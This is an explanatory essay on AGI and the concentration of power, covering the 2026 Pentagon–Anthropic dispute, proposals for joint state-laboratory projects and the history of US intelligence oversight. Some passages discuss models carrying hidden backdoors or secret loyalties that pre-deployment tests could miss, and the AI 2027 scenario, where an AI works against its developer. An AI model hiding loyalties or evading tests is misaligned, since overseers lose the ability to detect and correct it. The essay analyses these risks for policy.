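Even if refusal could survive retraining, not everyone wants it, and Hall sets out the case against it. A request to score citizens' engagement or speed up content moderation might come from an honest administrator or from a secret police force, and the model usually has too little information to tell which. Democracies already have elections, courts and laws to control officials. If a company's model determines which orders the government may carry out, unelected people gain power over elected officials.

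OpenAI is sympathetic to this view. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of the social good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI also says in its principles for national security partnerships that democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI.

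Although OpenAI wants elected governments to decide, the same principles list things it will not support for any government, including mass domestic surveillance and the use of AI to get around elections, audits or the laws that govern public authority.

The case for refusal is that lawful officials carry out self-coups, so a model that always defers to them would not obstruct one. Human soldiers also lack full information, but democracies still expect them to refuse a plainly criminal order. If a model refuses, the official can still look for a person to do the job, and that person can refuse, resign or testify later. The objection about private power is much weaker against a model that only declines to help than against one that tries to stop the official. Askell and colleagues similarly prefer that Claude raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own.

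Law-following AI partly answers the complaint about private companies, because elected legislators write the laws. It would still face the problem Davidson raises, of a president and a court that disagree, and it would fail against a leader who changes the law first, as Orbán did in Hungary. Pattison and colleagues' results suggest that today's models would keep defending the new rules even when they could explain what was wrong with them. Askell and colleagues try to avoid this by telling Claude that its support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This protects better against a captured legislature, but it relies on Anthropic's idea of a proper check.

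A short list of forbidden acts seems easier to defend than either broad obedience or broad discretion. Besides the rule about keeping machines out of the legislature, the list could include other things that no honest official needs a machine to do, such as helping to cancel an election. Legislators could write and publish the list, so that a machine that refused would be following a public decision instead of a company's opinion. The list would protect very little, though, if the president or the company could change it alone.

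## The Pentagon and Anthropic: who may limit military AI

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans came from the company's supply terms, not from legislation. When Anthropic refused to remove them, the government tried to cut it off from all federal work, and two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal.

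The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on 27 August. Lin took most of her facts from emails and sworn statements that neither side disputed. She calls the Pentagon the Department of War, a name the Trump administration adopted in 2025.

### How the dispute unfolded

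American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a special version, Claude Gov. By January 2026 its terms were looser than the public ones and allowed the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always ruled out the two uses on the list. Lin describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

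At first, the Pentagon did not regard the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address.

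On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every department contract for AI services. Exempting Anthropic would then have required an exception to that policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might sabotage or spy on government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

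The two threats contradict each other, since one implies that the company is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. Lin later counted this contradiction against the government. The second threat matters more for the argument about AGI, because it would have let the government keep the AI while removing the supplier's say in how to use it. Hegseth did not carry it out, so neither court had to decide whether the Act allows it.

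Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and many other agencies cut off access to Claude.

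On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under one of the laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The two cases arise from the same dispute but raise different legal questions.

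| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **What the court reviewed** | Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 | The designation under section 4713 |
| **Who can pose a risk under that law** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Why the government acted** | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| **Was the procedure fair?** | No, the company had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it had a fair chance to respond afterwards |
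| **Result** | All three actions unlawful | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin called the government's record "slim". It rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation or hide a backdoor in it. But Anthropic presented uncontradicted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before use. The government's lawyers then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI whose workings are hard to inspect.

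The remaining issue was the loss of trust, which Michael attributed in his memo largely to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech. She also found that the law gave Hegseth no power to forbid defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Anthropic lost on one point, its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

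MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government told the appeals court this ruling did not settle the other case, because the two designations were distinct actions. Two of the three judges on the panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, sided with the Pentagon. Their opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relies on the broader wording of section 4713, which covers anyone who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use.

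Anthropic argued that the law was about hostile states and other bad actors. The majority replied that "manipulate" can simply mean to control something skilfully, and that what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". These quotations come from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

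The third judge, Karen Henderson, dissented. She read the same law as a defence against "nefarious actors" who use deception, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. As CCIA reports, she warned that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a security risk merely by being willing and able to enforce terms that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. She therefore thought the law did not authorise the designation, and she did not address the free speech question, as Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* appears to be mistaken in reporting that she thought Anthropic did fit the law's definition. At the hearing in May she had already called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Courthouse News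 reported.

### Where the courts really disagree

The judges disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also interpreted the same events differently. According to the extract in Reason, the D.C. Circuit majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon acted only when the negotiations failed. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for about two years without complaint, and that the punishment came the day after Amodei criticised the government in public. Both are right about the dates, but Amodei's statement of 26 February was both a public criticism and a final refusal, so we can't tell from its timing which of the two provoked the government.

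Michael's friendly email of 4 March is better evidence. It fits the majority's explanation quite well, because a department worried about a contract term would naturally keep negotiating over it. It fits badly with his memo two days earlier, in which he called the company an unacceptable threat, and with the government's later position in Lin's court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract. The government had a believable reason to stop buying from Anthropic but very little evidence that the company was a saboteur.

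The courts also emphasised different kinds of limit. The D.C. Circuit stressed the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Lin concentrated on the two contractual limits, which could not stop Claude from doing a task. One such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is a weak example by Lin's account, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. But the Pentagon also complained of refusals in its own work, according to Courthouse News, so its concern had some basis.

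On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The law professor Kevin Frazier supports the company's reading in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words showed which threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

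Both rulings can stand until a higher court changes either one. The Pentagon may bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Civilian agencies may use Claude, and defence contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

### The case for the Pentagon

Elected officials answer to voters for how they use force, but voters can't remove a supplier's leader, such as Amodei, for a bad decision about a war. Nor would anyone accept a missile manufacturer that sold its missiles on condition that it could object to certain targets. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

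This uncertainty has already come up in practice. Michael said in a sworn statement that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the blacklisting that the company had no objection, but a commander can't wait for a supplier's management to decide what its contract means. The terms "mass surveillance" and "autonomous warfare" are also vague. They could be read to include or exclude a system that tracks thousands of phones near a military base, or a drone that picks its own target after a human approves the area.

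Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly restricted AI might shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Unlike a contractual limit, a limit trained into a model could make it refuse. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Even if Anthropic promised to remove a restriction, the Pentagon would find it hard to check that the model no longer followed it.

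The government's lawyers said they feared that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" Claude to reflect its own moral and political views. This resembles Forethought's warning about secret loyalties. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could test each model before using it, but Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that such tests could easily miss a hidden loyalty. The Pentagon is right to want better ways to inspect the AI it buys, but it has just as much reason to inspect models from companies that accept its terms, since a supplier with a secret loyalty would have good reason to look cooperative.

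None of this explains why the government had to do more than change suppliers. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another company. A Lawfare commentator wrote that if Hegseth only wanted AI without such limits, "all he had to do was take his business elsewhere". Barring military contractors from any dealings with Anthropic did not make military operations more reliable.

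### Why "lawful" may not be enough

Anthropic's strongest argument concerns surveillance. Most of the laws that protect Americans' privacy date from a time when watching a person took a lot of work. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. This did limited harm while nobody had time to read all the data. If an analyst needed one working day to assemble a file on one person, files on all 340 million Americans would take almost 1.4 million analysts a year. No agency could hire that many, so the cost of labour limited surveillance that the law allowed.

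AI could remove that protection without anyone breaking or changing a law. An "any lawful use" clause would allow this because it forbids only what the law already forbids. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, so even a proper request could give an official too much data.

The executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first whether something is lawful. If the programme is secret, a court may not consider the question for years. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule on Yoon's martial law decree, even though he had announced it on television. The rules on autonomous weapons are even easier to change, because the main one has long been a Pentagon directive that a defence secretary can rewrite.

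Nothing in Lin's account of the facts shows that the Pentagon planned mass surveillance of Americans. Its officials may have wanted the clause for the reason they gave, to keep a supplier out of military decisions. But later officials with worse intentions could use the same permission without having to ask for it again.

Congress could close the gap by writing both limits into law. The limits would then bind every supplier and every agency, and no company would be telling elected officials what to do. Until Congress acts, any limit on surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee would have to come from a private company.

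### What one company's refusal achieved

Anthropic's limits gave the public less protection than either side implied. If officials had secretly used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably not have known. Without a way to see or stop a forbidden use, it could only complain and stop selling, which is much less than the "veto power" over the military that Hegseth accused it of trying to seize.

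The Pentagon also had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei at their meeting that many of them had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time of the break, which showed how quickly the government could turn to another company. In a leaked memo that Lin describes, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in that deal was "safety theater", though he was hardly a neutral judge of a rival.

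Anthropic's refusal still forced a public debate about surveillance and autonomous weapons, which a quietly signed contract would not have done. But the courts did not make the company's limits binding. Lin, who ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything, protected its right to refuse and to say why, but even she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

That right is worth much less if using it could ruin a company. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Other AI companies could see how much they might lose by refusing, and a smaller one might go out of business before it could win in court.

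In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while the case proceeded. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. Judges usually defer to the executive in wartime, and a government racing to AGI would probably ask them to treat the race as a similar emergency. Yet the administration did not ignore the courts. After Lin blocked the measures before her in March, it appealed without asking for an emergency suspension of her order.

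A stronger company veto would have its own dangers. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, Anthropic was offering flexibility, but the arrangement would have been worse than a fixed, published ban that applied equally to every president. An executive who grants exceptions by telephone could favour one president over another, and the public might never learn of it.

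Anthropic and the Pentagon could stop working together because other companies sold similar models. If one laboratory were far ahead of the rest, a government that believed it was in a race could not easily buy elsewhere. It could accept the laboratory's terms, which would give a few executives great power over the state. Otherwise it would have to take control of the system forcibly, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, and the president would then have an AI whose makers could no longer refuse his demands. Competition between suppliers avoids that choice, but it also lets the government look for the supplier with the fewest scruples.

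## A joint state and laboratory project: merged leadership and oversight

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a separate organisation with its own managers, lawyers and customers. In a joint project, a government and one or more AI laboratories would run a national AGI programme together and could settle such a dispute in private. This would appeal to a state in a hurry, but outsiders would lose one of their few ways of learning what a government wants its AI to do.

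### Three ways to build one

The most drastic method is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of the laboratories. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis considers this unlikely. The industry had already attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding, and some leading laboratories belong to companies such as Google that build their other products around the laboratories' models. American politicians also tend to credit private competition for their country's lead, so they would be reluctant to abolish it.

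A looser form is a consortium held together by contracts. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028 because, he argues, no start-up can handle superintelligence. He compares the arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin. The laboratories and cloud companies would join more or less voluntarily, a few hundred top researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. Shareholders would still own the companies, but the national security agencies would in effect direct the work.

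Little of this had happened by May 2026, when Dubach compared the predictions with events in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not voted trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but private money may have weakened the case for a federal programme. At their peaks, the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of US output, which would be roughly $100 billion a year today. Investors have committed about that much each year to Stargate, a single data-centre venture, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis.

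Convergence Analysis instead expects the state to take control gradually, in a process it calls soft nationalisation. Officials would start with mild measures, such as a permanent liaison officer inside each laboratory, much as the nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at power stations. After a scare, they might insist on running the laboratory jointly with its executives through a management committee. If that was not enough, they could demand seats on the board and then a say in choosing executives, as the government did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. Even then, the companies might remain legally private.

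The gradual route also gives Congress less say. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* points out that the executive can tighten export controls or invoke emergency economic powers without a vote, but nationalisation would need one. A president could therefore gain a lot of influence over the laboratories before Congress had to decide whether it wanted a joint project.

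### How the partners stop checking each other

Oversight weakens when the officials who should inspect a laboratory also become responsible for its success. An official who has promised the president a superintelligence before China gets one has a strong reason to overlook a worrying test result, while an ordinary regulator loses nothing if a company misses a deadline. The United States made the same mistake with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies.

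Officials and executives would then depend on each other. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) suggest that companies could tell the government about the advanced systems they use internally and receive energy and better security in return. This is a sensible trade, since the government currently knows too little about those systems. But it also gives both partners a reason to keep quiet if the project breaks the law. A company that relies on the state for electricity will hesitate to accuse it of misusing AI, and agencies will be reluctant to shut down a model they depend on.

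Secrecy deters or excludes most of the people who might object. An engineer who can now take a complaint to a newspaper could go to prison for doing so with classified information, and security officers would decide who could work on the project. Other laboratories have the expertise to recognise a suspicious result, but they would have joined the project or lost access to its work. The project would also have less commercial reason to sell its best models, so courts, journalists and opposition parties might have to use much weaker AI than the government they were trying to check. Forethought warns about this kind of exclusive access, which could arise without anyone planning it.

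By then, few people would know enough to take part in decisions. A small committee of officials and executives would decide what the AI may do. Its members could gradually gain that power without planning to, as Davidson expects of company executives.

Congress could interrupt this process by giving an outside inspector full access to the project and a separate budget, and requiring the inspector to report to legislators from both parties. This would be much easier to set up before the project began than after its leaders had become used to working without an inspector.

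### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes such a committee in detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. It is a fictional scenario written as a forecast, so it can show how a joint project might go wrong but not how likely that is.

In the story, a whistleblower reveals in October 2027 that the leading American company, OpenBrain, has built an AI that may be working against it. The White House expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down after the staff protest. The government then tells the public that OpenBrain used to be out of control but is now under proper oversight.

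The committee has to decide whether to keep using the suspect AI while a Chinese project is only a couple of months behind. In one ending it votes 6 to 4 to carry on, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other it votes to slow down, and the company's researchers build a system they can control. The president also uses the Defense Production Act to make five trailing American companies give up most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%.

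The domestic danger appears in this second, happier ending, after the technical problem is solved. Some committee members imagine using the obedient AI to take over the world. Others prefer democracy and fear that their colleagues will outmanoeuvre them, so they quickly give Congress more oversight, and the publicity makes an open power grab too difficult. But the committee keeps most of its control over the superintelligence. In 2028, both presidential candidates try to please the committee as well as the voters.

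Democracy survives in the story because a few members have scruples and act in time, and because the members don't trust one another. No rule requires any of this. The measure that keeps the AI under control also removes the companies that could have competed with the project. This problem is realistic, because a government that wanted to slow the whole industry would find it easier to manage one laboratory than six.

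Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they don't endorse many of the choices in that ending. They also chose who sat on the committee and how its members voted, and a real committee could turn out better or worse. Even their committee is probably safer than a chief executive acting alone, who would not have to persuade five other people. But in the story, the government learns about the danger from a leak, and a fully classified project would make such a leak less likely.

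### What exists in December 2026

The United States had no joint AGI project in early December 2026. It had three smaller arrangements that each contained some of the parts.

| | Detachment 201 | Genesis Mission | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | June 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
| **Members** | Four technology executives | The Energy Department, its national laboratories and partner companies | The intelligence director and other senior officials |
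| **Powers** | To advise the Army | To combine federal data and supercomputers for research | To coordinate policy and collect incident reports |
| **Answers to** | The Army | The energy secretary, with Congress controlling the money | The president and his chief of staff |

Detachment 201 is the smallest example. On 13 June 2025 the Army made four current and former technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Lieutenant colonel is the highest Reserve rank that a president can grant without the Senate's consent. They were to serve about 120 hours a year, and the Army promised to keep them away from business involving their employers.

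Three days later the Pentagon announced a contract worth up to $200 million with OpenAI. No public evidence connects the two events, but they show why outsiders can't easily check a promise of separation. Detachment 201 is still far from a joint project. Its members give advice, but they don't command any AI systems and can't commit their companies to anything.

The Genesis Mission has more resources. In his order of November 2025, President Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and directed the Energy Department to build a shared platform where AI can use federal scientific data and the national laboratories' supercomputers. About two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed cooperation agreements the following month. The energy secretary runs the mission and reports on it to the president every year.

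The mission is less of a joint project than it appears, because it aims for results in fields such as energy and materials, and the companies keep their own models, managers and customers. But a later government that wanted a joint project would already have much of the groundwork, including secure computing sites, agreements with the main companies and a procedure for vetting outside researchers.

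The Super Intelligence Force is closest to the top of government and has the least formal power. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force has no budget and no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

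The charter that the force adopted on 15 October gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated", but that its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The members may also struggle to agree, because they must reconcile Cabinet factions that *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes as "fiercely divided".

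For now, the force relies on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed in September. Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing but declined to join. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the force and the signatories agreed on 3 December that each company will form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, which falls well short of the independent access that Forethought recommends.

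The force falls short of a joint project because it doesn't own, fund or direct any laboratory's work, and no company executive is among its leaders. Its members' other jobs are more concerning. Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and then wrote the memo calling it a security risk, will build the system through which Anthropic and its competitors report their failures. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic while also coordinating with them. So one small group of officials buys AI from the companies, investigates them and promotes their industry. Ferguson's investigation also suggests that the government is not yet the companies' partner, because a partner would probably have dropped it.

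The president could change the balance with little warning. In June he signed a memorandum that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and tells security agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centres, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). If he also let the Super Intelligence Force approve new models, the country would have something like the committee in *AI 2027*, and Congress would not have chosen its members.

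### The case for a single project

Security is the most common argument for centralisation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up such a project, says Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. Inspectors would also have only one organisation to examine, and Western companies would no longer have to cut corners to stay ahead of one another.

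Aschenbrenner also doubts that anyone should trust a private chief executive with superintelligence, because such a person might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the state at least has elections, courts and a military chain of command, which have long restrained people with dangerous weapons. A company has a board, but its chief executive may be able to replace it.

This argument is right about companies. A government that controlled the only project could stop a laboratory head from building a private army or making military software secretly loyal to him or her. But government control would give the same tools to a president, who already commands the army, and would weaken several of the people who could stop a self-coup.

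### The case for several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power. This is partly because fewer people could notice wrongdoing in a single project. If five rival laboratories each had an independent 20% chance of discovering a secret loyalty in a competitor's model, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one of them would find it. The chance would be lower if the laboratories used the same tests and therefore missed the same things, but a single project would have no rivals that could find it.

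Rival companies can also resist a takeover. If one company's AI began helping a usurper, the others could offer comparable systems to Congress, state governments or loyal parts of the army. Competition gives companies a reason to sell capable models widely in ordinary times, so a court or a newspaper would already have them when a crisis came. A single project could promise the same access, but Forethought points out that its leaders could withdraw the promise later, whereas a competing company that stopped selling would lose its customers.

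The security argument for a single project is weaker than it looks. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would be a more valuable target, and China might attack it earlier and with greater effort. A very large project would still have thousands of employees and many buildings to protect. The government could instead require strong security at several laboratories and help pay for it, though Forethought says it lacks the expertise to be sure this would work.

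It is also unclear whether centralisation would help against China. Combining the companies' chips could speed up American research and widen the American lead, leaving more time for caution. But bureaucracy and lost competition could slow the project, and China might respond by combining its own laboratories.

The decision partly depends on how a government ranks the risks. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes control below 10%. Someone who thinks 50% is more realistic might accept a greater danger of dictatorship in exchange for a project that could stop all dangerous research at once. But a single project helps only if its leaders are willing to stop, which would be politically difficult for them if the project was founded to beat China.

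Some supporters of centralisation say it will happen anyway because training costs keep rising. Forethought gives a reason to doubt this. If a leading model costs $50 billion to train and customers will pay $120 billion in total, two companies can split the market, take in $60 billion each and still make a profit. A second company becomes unprofitable only when total revenue falls below twice the cost of training. High costs favour a small number of laboratories, but they don't by themselves reduce that number to one.

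A compromise would centralise only the riskiest work. One public project could train and test the most powerful models, then share slightly weaker versions with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The law could forbid the project to lobby, advertise or sell services itself. This would keep dangerous research in one place while spreading many of its benefits. But the companies would not be real rivals to the project, because they would all depend on it for their models, and a secret loyalty in the original models could pass into every weaker version.

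If the only concern is domestic power, several projects look safer than one, provided they really are independent. A president could control six companies almost as easily as one if they all report to the same task force, use the same government computing sites and need the same officials' approval. The better measure is the number of organisations that could refuse an order from the White House and still have the chips, staff and money to carry on.

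## US intelligence agencies since 1945: how civilian control failed and was partly restored

A national AGI project would do much of its work in secret, so the public would depend on the few outsiders allowed to inspect it. Americans already depend on such people to supervise their intelligence agencies. Civilian control means that elected and lawful civilian authorities can direct, inspect and stop these agencies. It has failed several times since 1945 without anything like a coup. Sometimes an agency did things its political superiors barely knew about, and at other times a president knew and the agency helped him get around Congress and the courts.

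### Telegrams, watch lists and covert action at home

Much of what the public knows about the early programmes comes from the Church Committee, a 1975–76 Senate inquiry led by Frank Church.

During the Second World War, military censors read the telegrams that entered and left the United States. When the war ended, Army officers asked the three main telegraph companies to keep supplying copies. The companies feared prosecution, but in 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured them that the Truman administration would protect them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later took over the arrangement, code-named SHAMROCK, and it lasted until May 1975. By then NSA analysts received about 150,000 of these telegrams a month. There is little sign that any president after Truman knew about it.

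From 1967 to 1973 the NSA also searched its intercepts for the names of about 1,650 Americans, in an operation called MINARET. The FBI, the CIA, the Secret Service and other agencies supplied the names. The NSA left its own name off the resulting reports to hide its role from everyone except those agencies. An NSA history declassified in 2013 shows that Senator Church was on the list.

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI went beyond surveillance and carried out more than 2,000 operations under the name COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", against communists, civil rights groups, the Ku Klux Klan and opponents of the Vietnam War. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) calls the name a misnomer, because the bureau was conducting covert action at home. Agents forged letters, tried to get people sacked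 and set rival groups against each other. In 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King secret recordings of his private life, with an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told some attorneys general and cabinet members about parts of COINTELPRO in vague terms, and they asked few questions.

No court approved any of these programmes. Congress left intelligence to a few senior committee chairmen, who mostly preferred not to know.

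The exposure began in March 1971, when antiwar activists stole the files of a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. One page contained the unexplained word COINTELPRO, and a television reporter sued the FBI until it released more files. MINARET ended in October 1973, when Attorney General Elliot Richardson learned of it and told the NSA to stop. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had also spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up Church's committee the following month.

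The investigators began with little expertise. Snider recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that he was 30 when he was offered a job on the committee's staff, and that the foreign intelligence apparatus was "quite literally, foreign to me". He got much of the SHAMROCK story from the NSA's retired deputy director, who agreed to talk.

The White House tried to prevent a public hearing on the NSA. President Ford was told in a memo circulated by Duval that "numerous requests and prolonged negotiations" had failed to stop it (*NSA Open Hearings*, 1975). The House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, which held its own hearings on the telegrams, also complained of intense pressure from the executive. The Senate hearing went ahead on 29 October 1975, and Church opened it by saying that most Americans did not know the agency's name (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*, 1975).

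The reforms were substantial. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House did the same in 1977. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get approval from a new secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Attorney General Edward Levi also wrote rules that limited the FBI's investigations of political groups.

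### The president's programme after 2001

On 4 October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept Americans' international calls and emails without the FISA court's approval if the agency believed one party had links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also began to collect bulk records of who phoned and emailed whom. The president had bypassed the court that Congress had created to approve such surveillance, although civilian control was working in the sense that the NSA was following an elected president's orders.

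The White House decided who could know about the programme. It cleared only one lawyer, John Yoo, in the Justice Department office that advises the executive on the law, and Yoo's superior did not know what he was writing. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme every few weeks, but Lincoln Daily News (2009), reporting on an inquiry by five inspectors general, says he did not learn the exact nature of the activities beyond wiretapping until March 2004. The FISA court's presiding judge heard about the programme in early 2002 but had no part in approving it.

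A few leaders in Congress received briefings. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that he could not evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter.

Jack Goldsmith took over the legal office in October 2003 and found serious errors in Yoo's opinions. The next renewal was due on 11 March 2004. According to the inspectors' report, as quoted in Opinio Juris' *Surveillance Showdown At Ashcroft’s Sick Bed* (2009), Ashcroft went into hospital a week earlier with severe pancreatitis. The decision therefore fell to his deputy, James Comey, who refused to sign. On the evening of 10 March, the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask him to sign instead. Ashcroft also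 refused and reminded them that Comey was in charge.

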